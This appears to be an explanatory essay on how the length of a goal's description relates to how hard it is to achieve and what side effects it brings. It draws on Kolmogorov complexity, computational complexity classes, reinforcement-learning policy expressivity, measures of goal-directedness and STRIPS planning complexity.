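# How the length of a goal's description relates to its difficulty and its side effects for AI agents

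## What counts as a short goal, and what counts as a hard one?

In the study of AI agents, a goal is a condition to bring about or a quantity to increase, and it can be stated without saying how to achieve it. "Switch on the lamp" and "maximise the bank balance" are both goals. Some goals take one line to state and others take many volumes, and this length may or may not indicate how difficult they are. Two branches of theoretical computer science can be used to measure length and difficulty. Algorithmic information theory counts the bits needed to specify something, and computational complexity theory counts the time or memory needed to compute something.

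A goal can be difficult in three ways. An agent may find it hard to achieve. The agent's designers may find it hard to instil, meaning that they struggle to get the agent to pursue that goal and no other. They may also find it hard to specify the goal so that pursuing it is safe. Four examples are enough to show that short goals can be hard to achieve and long ones easy.

| | Easy to achieve | Hard to achieve |
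|---|---|---|
| **Short to describe** | Switch on a lamp | Find an input whose SHA-512 hash is all zeros |
| **Long to describe** | Copy out a given random million-digit string | Build an aircraft to a full specification |

SHA-512 is a standard function that turns any message into 512 bits that look random, and its designers meant it to be impossible to reverse in practice. Without a shortcut, the only way to find a message that gives all zeros is to try one after another. Each try has a 1 in 2^512 chance of success, so the search should take about 10^154 tries, although checking each one takes a tiny fraction of a second. Copying the million digits takes a million small steps but no thought. The aircraft goal is both long to describe and hard to achieve, because the specification covers every part and people have to make each one, test it and fit it to the others.

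As far as anyone knows, the hash example is hard, but nobody has proved that no shortcut exists. This caveat has some force because Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI, reported that while testing unreleased models, the two companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement names no algorithm, but it exempts the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards body. One of those standards builds signatures out of hash functions, including SHA-512, so the example probably stands.

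### Description length

Counting letters is a poor way to measure a goal, since the count changes with the wording. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at something better, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the thing in question. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the usual modern form. Fix a universal machine U, an idealised computer that can run any program. The description length of a string x, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is then

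K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x },

where p is a program and |p| is its length in bits. (There is a technical proviso that no valid program is the beginning of another, so that the machine can tell where a program ends.)

Measuring a goal's description length requires writing the goal as a string. One way is to write a test, a program that takes an outcome and checks whether it meets the goal or, if the goal concerns a quantity, returns the amount. The goal's description length is then the length of the shortest such test. The test for the all-zeros hash computes SHA-512 and compares the result with zero, which takes about a page of code. Mathematical goals can be just as compact. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) includes a program that checks the even numbers in turn and halts only if it finds a counterexample to the Goldbach conjecture, the statement that every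 even number larger than 2 is the sum of two primes. A few thousand bits are enough for this program.

The random million-digit string almost certainly has no short description, and a counting argument in the same notes explains why. There are 2^n strings of n bits but only 2^(n−c) − 1 programs shorter than n − c bits, so fewer than one string in 2^c has a program that short. With c = 20, fewer than one string in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits. A million random decimal digits hold about 3.3 million bits, so almost certainly no program much shorter than that will print them. The first million digits of pi look just as random, but a very short program prints them.

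The length of the shortest program for x depends on the machine U, but only up to a constant. If we take the shortest program for x in one programming language and put an interpreter for that language, written in a second language, in front of it, we get a program for x in the second language. The new program is longer than the original by the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every x. This is the invariance theorem: for any two universal machines U and U′ there is a constant c such that |K_U(x) − K_U′(x)| ≤ c for every x.

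On the size of the constant, *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004) quotes Kolmogorov's 1965 guess that estimates made in different reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. A few hundred bits are negligible for the text of *War and Peace*, Kolmogorov's example, but not for everyday goals. "Maximise the bank balance" has 25 characters, which is 200 bits in ordinary computer text, and "win at chess" has 96 bits. An uncertainty of hundreds of bits is larger than either, so a change of language could change which goal counts as shorter.

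A universal machine can be designed to give any string x, however long, a one-bit description. It prints x whenever its program starts with a 1, and when the program starts with a 0, it runs the rest of the program as an ordinary universal machine would. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) accepts this and responds with what it calls a soft assumption, that the reference machine should be "natural", perhaps in the sense of having a short interpreter on some machine that everyone accepts. It then concedes that there is no agreement on which machine that would be. Comparing the lengths of two short goals therefore only makes sense within one language, fixed in advance, and even then small differences should count for little.

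There is a further obstacle, which no choice of language removes: no program can compute K. Bédard's proof turns an old paradox into an argument. Suppose a program M could compute the description length of any string. Then someone could write a second program that runs through all strings in order, uses M on each, and prints the first one with a description length above a million bits. If M and the surrounding instructions take 10,000 bits, writing down the number one million adds about 40 more. The result is a program of roughly 10,040 bits that prints a string which, by assumption, no program of a million bits or fewer can print. So M cannot exist. (The paradox is Berry's, about "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less", a phrase that describes the number in nineteen.)

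Anyone can show that a goal is short by producing a short description of it, but it is usually impossible to prove that a long-looking goal has no short description. Chaitin proved that any given system of axioms has a fixed limit k, above which it cannot prove a lower bound on the length of any string's shortest description, even though many strings have no description that short. So when people call a goal long, they usually mean that nobody has found a shorter way to describe it.

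### What the sentence leaves to the listener

The 96 bits of "win at chess" are enough for a person who knows chess. They would be useless to one who had never heard of it. The measure that captures this is conditional description length, the number of bits still needed when the reader already has some knowledge y:

K(x | y) = min { |p| : U(p, y) = x }.

The only change is that the machine now receives y alongside the program, and the bits in y aren't counted. By the chain rule, the number of bits needed to describe the rules of chess and the goal together equals, up to a constant, the bits for the rules plus the bits for the goal given the rules. The rules make up nearly all of the total. They include the moves of six kinds of piece, castling, en passant, promotion, check, stalemate and the various draws, and even very compact programs for them take thousands of bits. Given the rules, a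 game has three possible results, so picking one takes at most two bits.

Given the rules, "win at chess" and "lose at chess" have practically the same description length, yet a player can lose by resigning on the first move but may be unable to win against a strong opponent. "Win at chess" also doesn't specify the opponent, the time limit, or which means of winning are acceptable, so the listener fills these in.

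In the essay *Occam's Razor*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a short sentence can convey a complex idea because its words are labels for concepts the listener already has. Replacing a whole sentence with the made-up word "Fnord!" shortens the message without simplifying its content, because somebody must first explain what "Fnord!" means. Yudkowsky also compares two explanations of lightning. Explaining to a person that an angry god causes it takes one short sentence, while explaining Maxwell's equations takes years of schooling. Yet a computer program that simulates Maxwell's equations is far easier to write than one that simulates a mind capable of anger.

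Psychology offers some support. Endress (2022), in *In defense of epicycles*, argues from work on perception, learning and reasoning that formal complexity depends on which basic representations and operations one assumes the learner has, and is generally unrelated to what people find easy to learn. Those basic representations and operations correspond to y. A goal that is short for one agent can be long for another that lacks the same background. This matters a good deal for machines, because a language model trained on human text already has most of what "chess" or "bank balance" stands for, while a learning program that starts from scratch has none of it.

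### Measures of difficulty

Difficulty here means the resources an agent needs to achieve a goal, and there are several, which need not move together.

- **Computing time and memory** suit goals that an agent can reach by calculation alone.
- **Number of steps** is the length of the shortest sequence of actions that gets there.
- **Number of trials** is how many attempts an agent makes before it succeeds or learns to succeed.
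- **Expert hours** are the time a skilled person would take over the same job.

The copying task takes a million steps but only one trial, while the hash task takes an enormous number of trials and then one step to submit the answer.

Theorists sort problems into classes by how the computing time or memory they require grows with the length of the input. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. NP contains those for which a computer can check a proposed proof of a "yes" in polynomial time, whether or not it could have found the proof. PSPACE contains those solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. EXPTIME contains those solvable in exponential time, where the input length, or a power of it, appears in the exponent. Each class includes the one before.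 Theorists have proved that EXPTIME is strictly larger than P, and they suspect but have not proved that each class is strictly larger than the one before it. A problem is "complete" for one of the larger classes if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time, which puts it among the hardest in the class.

These complexity classes describe families of problems whose inputs grow without limit, not single goals. Chess on the usual board has a finite number of positions, so a gigantic lookup table could in principle solve it in constant time. The classification is informative only for chess generalized to boards of any size.

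Discussing steps and trials requires some terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards. The **environment** is the set of states an agent can be in and how its actions change them. A **policy** is a rule that says what the agent does in each situation. A **reward function** expresses a goal to a learning agent by assigning numbers to states or outcomes. If a household robot has to turn on a lamp, the environment is the room, the reward function might give 1 when the lamp is on and 0 otherwise, and the policy is the rule that gets the robot from the door to the switch. The reward function is tiny, but the policy may be large because it has to get the robot around the furniture. A **side effect** is a change caused by pursuing the goal but not mentioned in its description, such as the robot knocking over a vase on the way.

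The number of trials an agent needs may not show how hard a goal is to achieve. Experimenters can't tell a rat what its goal is, so they reward the right behaviour with food. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, point out that testing machines by reward has the same drawback, because it confounds solving the task with learning what the task is. An agent that needs ten thousand trials may have found the goal hard to achieve, or it may have spent most of them finding out what the goal was.

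### A scale that mixes the two

The phrase "goal complexity" makes it easy to confuse the length of a goal's description with its difficulty. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) use it in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* for one of four properties by which regulators might classify AI agents, alongside autonomy, efficacy and generality. In a footnote, they suggest measuring it by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description of a goal and the conditions for achieving it. They also suggest entropy, computational complexity and the number of interacting components. Their proposed levels of goal complexity are instead based on what an agent can do with subgoals.

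| Level | What the agent does | Complexity class in the footnotes | Systems at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GC.0 | Pursues no goal | – | – |
| GC.1 | Pursues one goal fairly directly | P | – |
| GC.2 | Pursues one goal through a more complex sequence of actions | – | AlphaGo |
| GC.3 | Breaks a goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Often NP | ChatGPT-3.5 |
| GC.4 | Balances and sequences many subgoals, some of them hard | Frequently NP | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools; Waymo's cars |
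| GC.5 | Also generates its own goals and interprets underspecified ones | Undecidable problems | – |

Description length appears only at the bottom of this scale, where a footnote sets it to zero for an entity with no goal. From GC.1 upwards, the footnotes use complexity classes instead, and these fit the levels badly. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is rated GC.2 because its only goal is to win. But Go on boards of growing size is EXPTIME-complete under Japanese rules, so it is at least as hard as any problem in NP, the class assigned to GC.3 and GC.4. GC.5 is matched with undecidable problems, which no program can solve in every case, so no agent running on a computer could reach that level by solving one.

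The scale is still useful for its purpose. A regulator has good reason to ask whether an agent forms its own subgoals because, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue, this makes its behaviour harder for people to check. But the answer describes the agent, not the goal, whose shortest description is the same whichever agent pursues it.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel open their paper by observing that switching off a light is easier than finding a suitable person to spend one's life with or setting the correct interest rate for a country. All three goals fit on one line, so the length of the sentence cannot explain the difference. The length of the test might explain part of it. One sensor reading settles whether a light is off, but "suitable" and "correct" leave the listener to supply many criteria, and a program that tested for either would be long. The all-zeros hash goal contains no such word and its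 test fits on a page, yet it is by far the hardest of the four.

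## Does a simple goal produce simple behaviour?

The lamp robot had a tiny reward function but might need a large policy. Whether simple goals generally lead to complicated behaviour depends partly on whether one looks at the outcome the agent brings about or the policy it follows to get there. It also depends on whether one counts only the length of a description or also the time needed to work out what it describes.

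### Values and outcomes

An agent with complicated values can still build a simple world. Suppose someone wants a house, a garden, a few close friends and as much gold as possible. The first three goals are bounded, meaning that the person can fully meet them, but the wish for gold is unbounded. On an ordinary income, this person lives much like anyone else. With the resources of a galaxy, they would use a negligible fraction to meet the bounded goals and turn the rest into gold, so the galaxy would be almost uniform even though their values were as complicated as before.

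If human values are like this, giving a powerful agent only the unbounded ones would be enough as long as the values are added together, so that extra gold makes up for a missing garden. If they are multiplied, so that gold is worth nothing to someone without friends, an agent given only the value for gold could destroy everything the person cares about. Nobody knows which human values keep growing with resources, or how they combine.

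A complicated result may not need a complicated goal either. Natural selection favours whatever leaves the most offspring, and that simple criterion has led to every living thing. An agent trying to fill the galaxy with gold would need starships, mines and a way of making gold out of other elements, none of which are in its goal's description. But things that look complicated can have short descriptions, as the digits of pi do.

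### Checking every outcome

A short argument shows that a simple goal always has at least one best outcome that is simple in this technical sense, provided the set of possible outcomes is finite and itself simple. Call the set X, and let R be the goal, written as a program that gives each outcome a score. Now write a program that goes through X one outcome at a time, scores each with R, remembers the best so far and prints it at the end. If it prints x*, then

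K(x*) ≤ K(R) + K(X) + c,

where K(X) is the length of the shortest program that lists X and stops, and the constant c covers the instructions for looping and comparing.

For the gold-filled galaxy, K(X) may be enormous, because the possible outcomes depend on where the stars are now, and recording billions of positions takes many bits. A detailed plan for conquering this galaxy would be long for the same reason, but the extra bits would describe the galaxy rather than the goal.

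The bound covers only the first best outcome on the list, and other best outcomes may be far more complex. For example, "find a number whose sine is zero" is a short goal. Zero meets it, but so does every other whole multiple of pi, including multiples so large and patternless that specifying one takes millions of bits.

If the goal is a pass-or-fail test, the set of options can even be infinite, as long as one of them passes. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. The theorem takes one line to state, but the known proofs rely on computers to check hundreds of cases. Even so, a short program can run through all possible proofs in order and print the first valid proof of the theorem. That program is a short description of the proof it prints, however long the proof is.

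The same reasoning applies to policies. An environment with finitely many states and actions has finitely many fixed policies, and a program can score them all. If the lamp robot's room has 100 squares and the robot can move in four directions, there are 4^100 policies, or about 10^60. Much faster methods exist for a room this simple, but scoring every policy is enough to prove that some best policy has a short description.

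### Adding the running time

The bound is little help in achieving the goal, because the program it relies on may take astronomically long to run. Given the code for SHA-512, "the first message whose hash is all zeros" is a complete description that takes only a few dozen bits as a program. Nobody knows what the message is, and finding it at a billion billion tries a second would take about 10^136 seconds, while the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old.

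Two measures from the 1970s and 1980s take this time into account. Charles Bennett's *logical depth* is, in one common version, the running time of the fastest program that is nearly as short as possible:

depth_b(x) = min { t(p) : U(p) = x and |p| ≤ K(x) + b }.

Here t(p) is the number of steps p takes, and b is a small allowance that lets a slightly longer program count if it is much faster. A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. A random string is also shallow, because its shortest program contains the string itself. An example of a deep string is a list of best moves, one for each of a million chess positions generated by some short program. The list runs to millions of bits, but the rules of chess and a loop that searches every continuation describe it in a few thousand bytes. As far as anyone knows, every program nearly that short has to search for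 an extremely long time.

Leonid Levin's measure combines length and time in a single number:

Kt(x) = min { |p| + log₂ t(p) : U(p) = x }.

Levin's measure adds one bit to a program's length for each doubling of its running time. For the all-zeros message, the search program is a few dozen bits long and makes about 2^512 tries at a few thousand steps each, which adds roughly 524 bits for time. A program that contains the message, which is about 512 bits long, needs hardly any time. Both programs total between 500 and 600 bits. By this measure, a program that searches blindly for an n-bit answer scores about the same as one that already contains it.

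Counting time makes the brute-force bound much weaker. It adds about log₂|X| to the right-hand side, where |X| is the number of outcomes, plus a little for scoring each one. If X contains every string of n bits, log₂|X| is n, so the bound is no lower than the length of the outcome written out in full.

### Policies that have to act quickly

Neither measure quite captures what a chess player needs during a game. A program that learns chess by playing against itself might have a 100-byte test for checkmate, 50,000 bytes of training code, and a trained neural network of a billion bytes. These sizes are made up but plausible.

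| Program | Length | Work before the game | Work for each move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkmate test | 100 bytes | None | Cannot choose moves |
| Exhaustive search using the test | A few thousand bytes, with the rules | None | Astronomical |
| Training code | 50,000 bytes | Perhaps a year | Small, once the network exists |
| Trained network | 1,000,000,000 bytes | None | Small |

The network's description length is at most about 50,000 bytes, because the training code reproduces it if the random choices in training come from a fixed seed. Levin's measure adds only about 85 bits for a year of computing at a billion billion steps a second. But a player with three minutes to move can't train for a year first, so it needs either the network's billion bytes or a lot of searching.

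Simple goals seem to need complicated behaviour. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, suggest that this may be a general property of intelligent systems, especially very competent ones. They borrow an example from Yudkowsky, in which a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a strange city. The visitor can predict where the drive will end without being able to predict a single turn. They expect human objectives to be too complicated to write down by hand. But they also expect that complexity to stay constant or grow slowly while agents' policies rapidly become more complex, which should widen the gap between the two.

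Theorists have proved versions of this by asking how large a network or circuit has to be to compute the best action directly. Dong, Luo and Ma (2020), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment whose state is a single number s between 0 and 1. Its rules are easiest to follow in binary:

1. Action 0 doubles s and drops anything before the point, which shifts all the binary digits one place to the left.
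2. Action 1 does the same and then adds 2^(−H), which changes the H-th digit. H is the horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter to the agent.
3. The agent earns 1 whenever the first digit is 1, less a small fee for using action 1.

Suppose H is 4 and s is 0.101001. Action 0 leads to 0.01001, whose fourth digit is 0. Action 1 leads to 0.01011, whose fourth digit is 1. Three more shifts bring that 1 to the front, where it earns a reward. So the best policy is to use action 1 exactly when digit H + 1 of the current state is 0.

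That digit flips back and forth as s goes from 0 to 1, so the best policy divides the line into 2^(H+1) intervals, which is 32 when H = 4 and about 2.5 × 10^30 when H = 100. The rules, by contrast, need at most three straight-line pieces for each action. The number of pieces limits which neural networks can represent the policy, because the most common kind computes functions made of straight pieces, and one with a single hidden layer of d neurons can have at most d + 1 pieces. Dong and colleagues proved that even a policy that earns 92% of the best possible reward needs a number of pieces exponential in H. No network with a fixed number of layers and a width polynomial in H can provide that many.

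The policy can still be described in one line, "look at digit H + 1". It is complicated only for a shallow network that has to build it from straight pieces. Looking k steps ahead using the simple rules also cuts the number of pieces the agent's stored function needs by a factor of 2^k, although a naive planner then takes 2^k times as long to choose an action.

To check whether this happens outside a hand-made example, Dong and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with at most four pieces in the rules for each action and a horizon of 10. In 8.6% of them, the best policy had more than 100 pieces. When they made the rules fluctuate more, 68.7% had best policies with more than 1,000 pieces. In one environment whose best policy had 765 pieces, a standard learning algorithm did not reach the optimum even with 16,384 hidden neurons and a million practice runs, while planning three steps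 ahead came close. The theorem proves that the gap can be huge, but it doesn't show how often this happens in more realistic tasks, such as controlling simulated robots, and a large enough network matched the best known performance in every one of those they tried.

Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, object that counting straight pieces is not a rigorous or general measure, and they use complexity classes instead. Their environment contains a 3-SAT problem, which is to determine whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that every clause, such as "a or b or not c", is satisfied. The agent sees the formula and first chooses between giving up for a guaranteed reward of 0.5 and trying to satisfy it. If it tries, it sets the variables one at a time, and at the end it receives 1 if the formula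 is true and 0 if not.

The rules of this environment are simple. Each step changes one variable and adds one to a counter, and the final check can test all the clauses in parallel. The model, meaning the transitions and rewards, is therefore in AC0, the class of functions that polynomial-size circuits can compute in a fixed number of parallel layers. But the best first action is to try to satisfy the formula if that is possible and to give up otherwise, so choosing correctly for every formula means solving 3-SAT, which is NP-complete. Computing the value function, the total reward the agent can expect from each state, is also NP-complete.

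This result doesn't depend on the kind of network. A short program can find the best first action by trying every setting of the variables, but with 100 variables there are about 10^30 settings. If P and NP differ, as most theorists believe, no program of any length can always find the best action in polynomial time. The goal never changes and the rules are easy to compute, so all the difficulty is in finding the best action.

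Feng and Zhong also describe an environment with a simple goal where the best policy is easy to compute but the value function, the reward the agent can expect, is hard to compute. The agent sees a circuit of logic gates and works out one gate at a time, earning a reward if the circuit's output is 1. Picking a gate whose inputs are already known is easy. Predicting the reward requires evaluating the whole circuit, which is P-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems in P and probably can't be sped up much by parallel computing.

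### Working back from behaviour to the goal

If behaviour is much more complicated than the goal behind it, the goal can serve as a compressed description of the behaviour. An arbitrary list of moves for a maze needs an entry for every square, so it gets longer as the maze gets larger, while "reach the exit" describes good moves in any maze. A program that works from a goal can also adapt when the goal changes. For example, a noughts-and-crosses program that searches for wins can play exactly like one that follows a stored table of moves, but if somebody changes what counts as winning, the program with the table will make the wrong moves.

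A short description isn't enough to make behaviour goal-directed, though. A machine that always presses the same button has a very short policy and does nothing to make sure that it can keep pressing. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, proposes a measure that deals with this by looking for a long policy with a short goal. For a policy π,

g(π) = max over R and M of [ min K(π′) − K(R, M) ].

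R is a candidate goal, and M is a universal machine that represents the agent's initial beliefs, under which environments with short programs on M are more likely. The minimum is over all policies π′ that do at least as well as π on R, given those beliefs. Suppose every policy that does at least as well as a certain chess player takes at least a million bits to describe, while the goal "win at chess" and suitable beliefs together take 10,000. Then the player's score is at least 990,000. The button-pressing machine scores close to zero because its policy is short. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes the score as roughly the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency.

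The subtraction also rules out a well-known trick. Any policy is perfect for the goal "do exactly what this policy does", but that goal has to contain the policy, so the two are equally long and the difference is zero.

The brute-force bound is a problem here too. A reader pointed out to Kosoy that a general-purpose optimiser can have very short code, and that a short formula can specify an enormous amount of computation for it to use. Such an agent might pursue its goal extremely well and still score low, because its policy has a short description. Kosoy agrees, calls the present version a toy model and expects a realistic one to count computation as well as length. The chess network could then score highly for the right reason, that playing well takes far more computation than recognising checkmate.

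Other researchers have looked for measures that are easier to compute. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define one based on maximum entropy and give algorithms for computing it in Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare two explanations of where a policy came from. Either the policy was picked at random, or a reward function was picked at random and the policy was chosen to be nearly optimal for it. They rate a policy as more goal-directed the better the second explanation fits compared with the first. In environments with ten states, a classifier trained to distinguish the two kinds of policy relied most on whether the policy stayed put, which goal-directed policies did less often.

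These measures estimate how goal-directed an agent is, but identifying its goal is harder. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that looking for the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour does not recover its goal. They model an agent as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy, perhaps badly. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and tries to find R by choosing the pair (p, R) with the shortest description.

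The proof needs only two steps. First, anyone who has p and R can compute π by applying one to the other, so K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c. No pair can be shorter than the policy itself by more than a constant. Second, three absurd pairs come within a constant of that limit:

- a planner that ignores rewards and always produces π, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else;
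- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.

Each absurd pair consists of π and a few fixed instructions, so the true pair can be simpler by at most a constant, even though the three goals contradict one another. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true pair is probably longer. For a human being, it would show what the person really wants, and so every bias that keeps their actions from serving it. The policy alone doesn't contain that information. This argument is less certain than the proof, but if it is right, a search for the simplest explanation would select the absurd pairs over the true one.

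Kosoy, by contrast, thinks that behaviour can reveal an agent's goal. The disagreement is largely about which planners to allow. Armstrong and Mindermann allow any planner, so the planner can encode the whole policy. Kosoy's planner always tries to maximise expected reward, so the policy could only be encoded in the goal, where its length is penalised. Kosoy conjectured that a perfectly goal-directed policy would then determine its goal almost uniquely. The conjecture was false as stated, because changing the reward for situations the policy never enters does not change its behaviour, but a weaker version may hold.

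Even then, Kosoy expects to recover the goal accurately only from agents that pursue it very well, and people often don't. Kosoy replies that people usually recognise and change their irrational behaviour once they learn about it, so it is better to treat that behaviour as error than as part of what they want. *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* proposes a similar measure, but suggests that if human behaviour comes from a large collection of separate evolved habits, there may be no goal that describes it in many fewer bits than a list of the habits would.

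## How hard can a short goal be for a planner that knows the rules?

An agent can fail because it doesn't know how its environment works, or because it knows and still can't work out what to do. In automated planning, a branch of AI, a planner starts with a full description of the environment, the starting state and the goal, so any difficulty lies in finding actions that lead from the start to the goal.

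### Facts, actions and goals

Much of the theory of planning uses STRIPS, a language named after the 1971 Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. Its simplest version describes the environment as a list of facts, each true or false. An action has preconditions, which are the values certain facts must have before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it then makes true or false. The goal lists the facts that must hold at the end, and all other facts may be true or false.

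*Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) gives the example of a person who is locked in at home without the keys and wants to be outside with the keys. In a slightly simplified version, three actions matter.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Get the keys | No keys | Has keys |
| Unlock the door | Has keys, door locked | Door unlocked |
| Leave | Inside, door unlocked | Outside |

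The plan is to take the three actions in that order. Three facts allow 2^3 = 8 states, and n facts allow 2^n. With 50 facts there are about 10^15 states, yet an action with two preconditions still takes one line to write and applies in a quarter of them. *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations* (Bäckström and Jonsson, 2012) describes a planning problem as a compact representation of a graph that is typically exponentially larger. The graph contains every state and every move between states, and a plan is a path through it.

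### A counter with one goal

A binary counter shows how long the route to a one-fact goal can be. Bäckström and Jonsson encode it with n facts, one for each bit and all 0 at the start, and one action per bit. Action i requires bit i to be 0 and all the lower bits to be 1. It sets bit i to 1 and the lower bits to 0, which adds 1 to the counter, as when 0111 becomes 1000.

If the goal is "the top bit is 1", the plan for five bits takes 16 steps: actions 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4, 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1 and 5. For n bits, it takes 2^(n−1) steps.

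| Bits | Actions | Preconditions in all the actions together | Steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 16 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 512 |
| 50 | 50 | 1,275 | about 5.6 × 10^14 |

An agent taking one action per second would need about 18 million years to set the top bit of the 50-bit counter. Each extra bit adds one action to the rules and doubles the number of steps, while the goal stays the same.

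The counter is hard only because it takes so many steps. Exactly one action is available in every state, so the agent never has to choose. The plan can also be described in about 50 short lines. Let F₁ be action 1, and let each later F_i be "do F_(i−1), then action i, then F_(i−1) again". The whole plan is then F₄₉ followed by action 50. Planning researchers call such named sub-plans macros, and for some families of planning problems an algorithm can quickly write a plan using macros even though the full sequence of actions is exponentially long.

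Bäckström and Jonsson proved that this doesn't work in general. Some problems have optimal plans that no method can compress. It is also unlikely that any algorithm can provide a compact plan, with actions that are quick to read off, for every solvable problem. An exhaustive search program is short, but, as in chess, it takes a very long time to find the next action.

### Deciding whether a plan exists

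A plan obviously exists for the counter, but a planner usually has to find out whether one does. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) proved that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

To see why a polynomial amount of memory is enough, note that a plan need never visit the same state twice, because the planner can cut out any loop. So if there is a plan, there is one with fewer than 2^n steps. Writing it down could take an exponential amount of memory, but the planner can check that it exists without writing it down:

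1. To find out whether state A leads to state B within N steps, try every possible halfway state C.
2. For each C, use the same method to check whether A leads to C within N/2 steps and whether C leads to B within N/2 steps.
3. Stop halving when only one step is left, and check whether a single action makes the change.

The halving goes only n levels deep, and the planner can reuse the memory from one half for the other, so it has to store only a few states at each level. For 50 facts, this comes to several thousand bits. But the method can be very slow, since trying every halfway state at all 50 levels could take around 10^767 checks. A planner that could store all 10^15 states would finish far sooner.

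The other half of the proof shows that planning is at least as hard as every other problem in PSPACE. Bylander turned a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape one square at a time, into a set of STRIPS actions. Some facts record which symbol is on each square, and others record the head's position and the machine's internal state. Three actions carry out a step in which the machine, in state q on square i, replaces symbol x with y, moves right and switches to state r.

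| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Head on square i in state q; symbol x on square i | Add "step in progress"; remove the head's position |
| Write | Step in progress; symbol x on square i | Put y on square i; remove x |
| Move | Step in progress; symbol y on square i | Head on square i + 1 in state r; remove "step in progress" |

"Step in progress" is a separate fact for each combination of square, state and symbol, so the planner can't mix up two steps. A final action adds the fact "accept" when the machine stops in an accepting state, and the goal is "accept". A plan exists exactly when the machine accepts its input. If the machine uses a polynomial amount of tape, the numbers of facts and actions are polynomial too, and no action needs more than two preconditions or two effects.

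So the same one-word goal can stand for any question in PSPACE, such as whether one player can force a win in a game with a limited number of moves, or whether a machine could ever enter a dangerous state. Liberatore's *Complexity Issues in Finding Succinct Solutions of PSPACE-Complete Problems* gives checking for dangerous states as a use for plans too long for anyone to carry out. An engineer would make the dangerous state the goal and hope that no plan exists.

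Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than P, so a fast method for deciding whether a plan exists may exist. The counter's difficulty doesn't depend on that question, because the counter takes at least 5.6 × 10^14 steps with any method.

The problem is PSPACE-complete even when each action has at most two preconditions and can change only one fact. Anders Jonsson and others proved this in 2014, according to *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026). Their proof refuted Bylander's conjecture that limiting actions to one effect and a fixed number of preconditions would make the problem easier.

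### Shrinking a goal to one fact

Bylander's proof happens to use a one-fact goal, but a planner can reduce any list of goal conditions to one. Suppose the goal is to make facts g₁ to g_k all true. Add a new fact, "done", which is false at the start, and one new action:

- **Sign off.** Preconditions: g₁, g₂, …, g_k. Effect: done.

If "done" becomes the goal, any plan for the old goal also works for the new one, provided the agent signs off at the end. No plan can reach "done" without first making all the original conditions true, so the difficulty changes by one step. Bylander calls the new fact a "supergoal".

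The same is true of building an aircraft to a full specification. Suppose an inspector signs off the finished aircraft only after checking every item in the specification. The builders' goal can then be stated as "get the inspector's signature", but building the aircraft is no easier. The specification is now part of the rules, as a very long precondition for the signature. By the chain rule, the rules and the goal together are about as long as before, but the goal's description length conditional on the rules has dropped from many volumes to a word.

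Conversely, adding a thousand facts that are already true and that no action can change lengthens a goal without changing how hard it is.

*Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (2019) distinguishes two possible sources of difficulty. *Domain complexity* is how the work grows with the rules when the goal is fixed, and *goal complexity* is how it grows with the goal when the rules are fixed. For ordinary STRIPS goals, domain complexity is much higher than goal complexity. Planning is PSPACE-complete even when the goal is fixed at "done". When the rules are fixed, the planner can work out the reachable states once, then check each of them against any new goal in time proportional to the goal's length.

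### When fewer goal conditions help

The sign-off action needs a precondition for every condition in the goal, so the trick fails in environments that forbid actions with that many preconditions. Bylander found that the number of goal conditions can greatly affect the difficulty of planning in such environments.

When every action has at most one precondition, but possibly many effects, planning is still PSPACE-complete if the number of goal conditions is unlimited. If there are at most some fixed number g of goal conditions, planning takes polynomial time. The algorithm works backwards from the goal. Each step replaces at least one condition with at most one precondition, so the planner never has to search through sets of more than g conditions. For 50 facts, the number of such sets is as follows:

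| Goal conditions | Sets of conditions to search |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 4,900 |
| 5 | about 68 million |
| 10 | about 10^13 |

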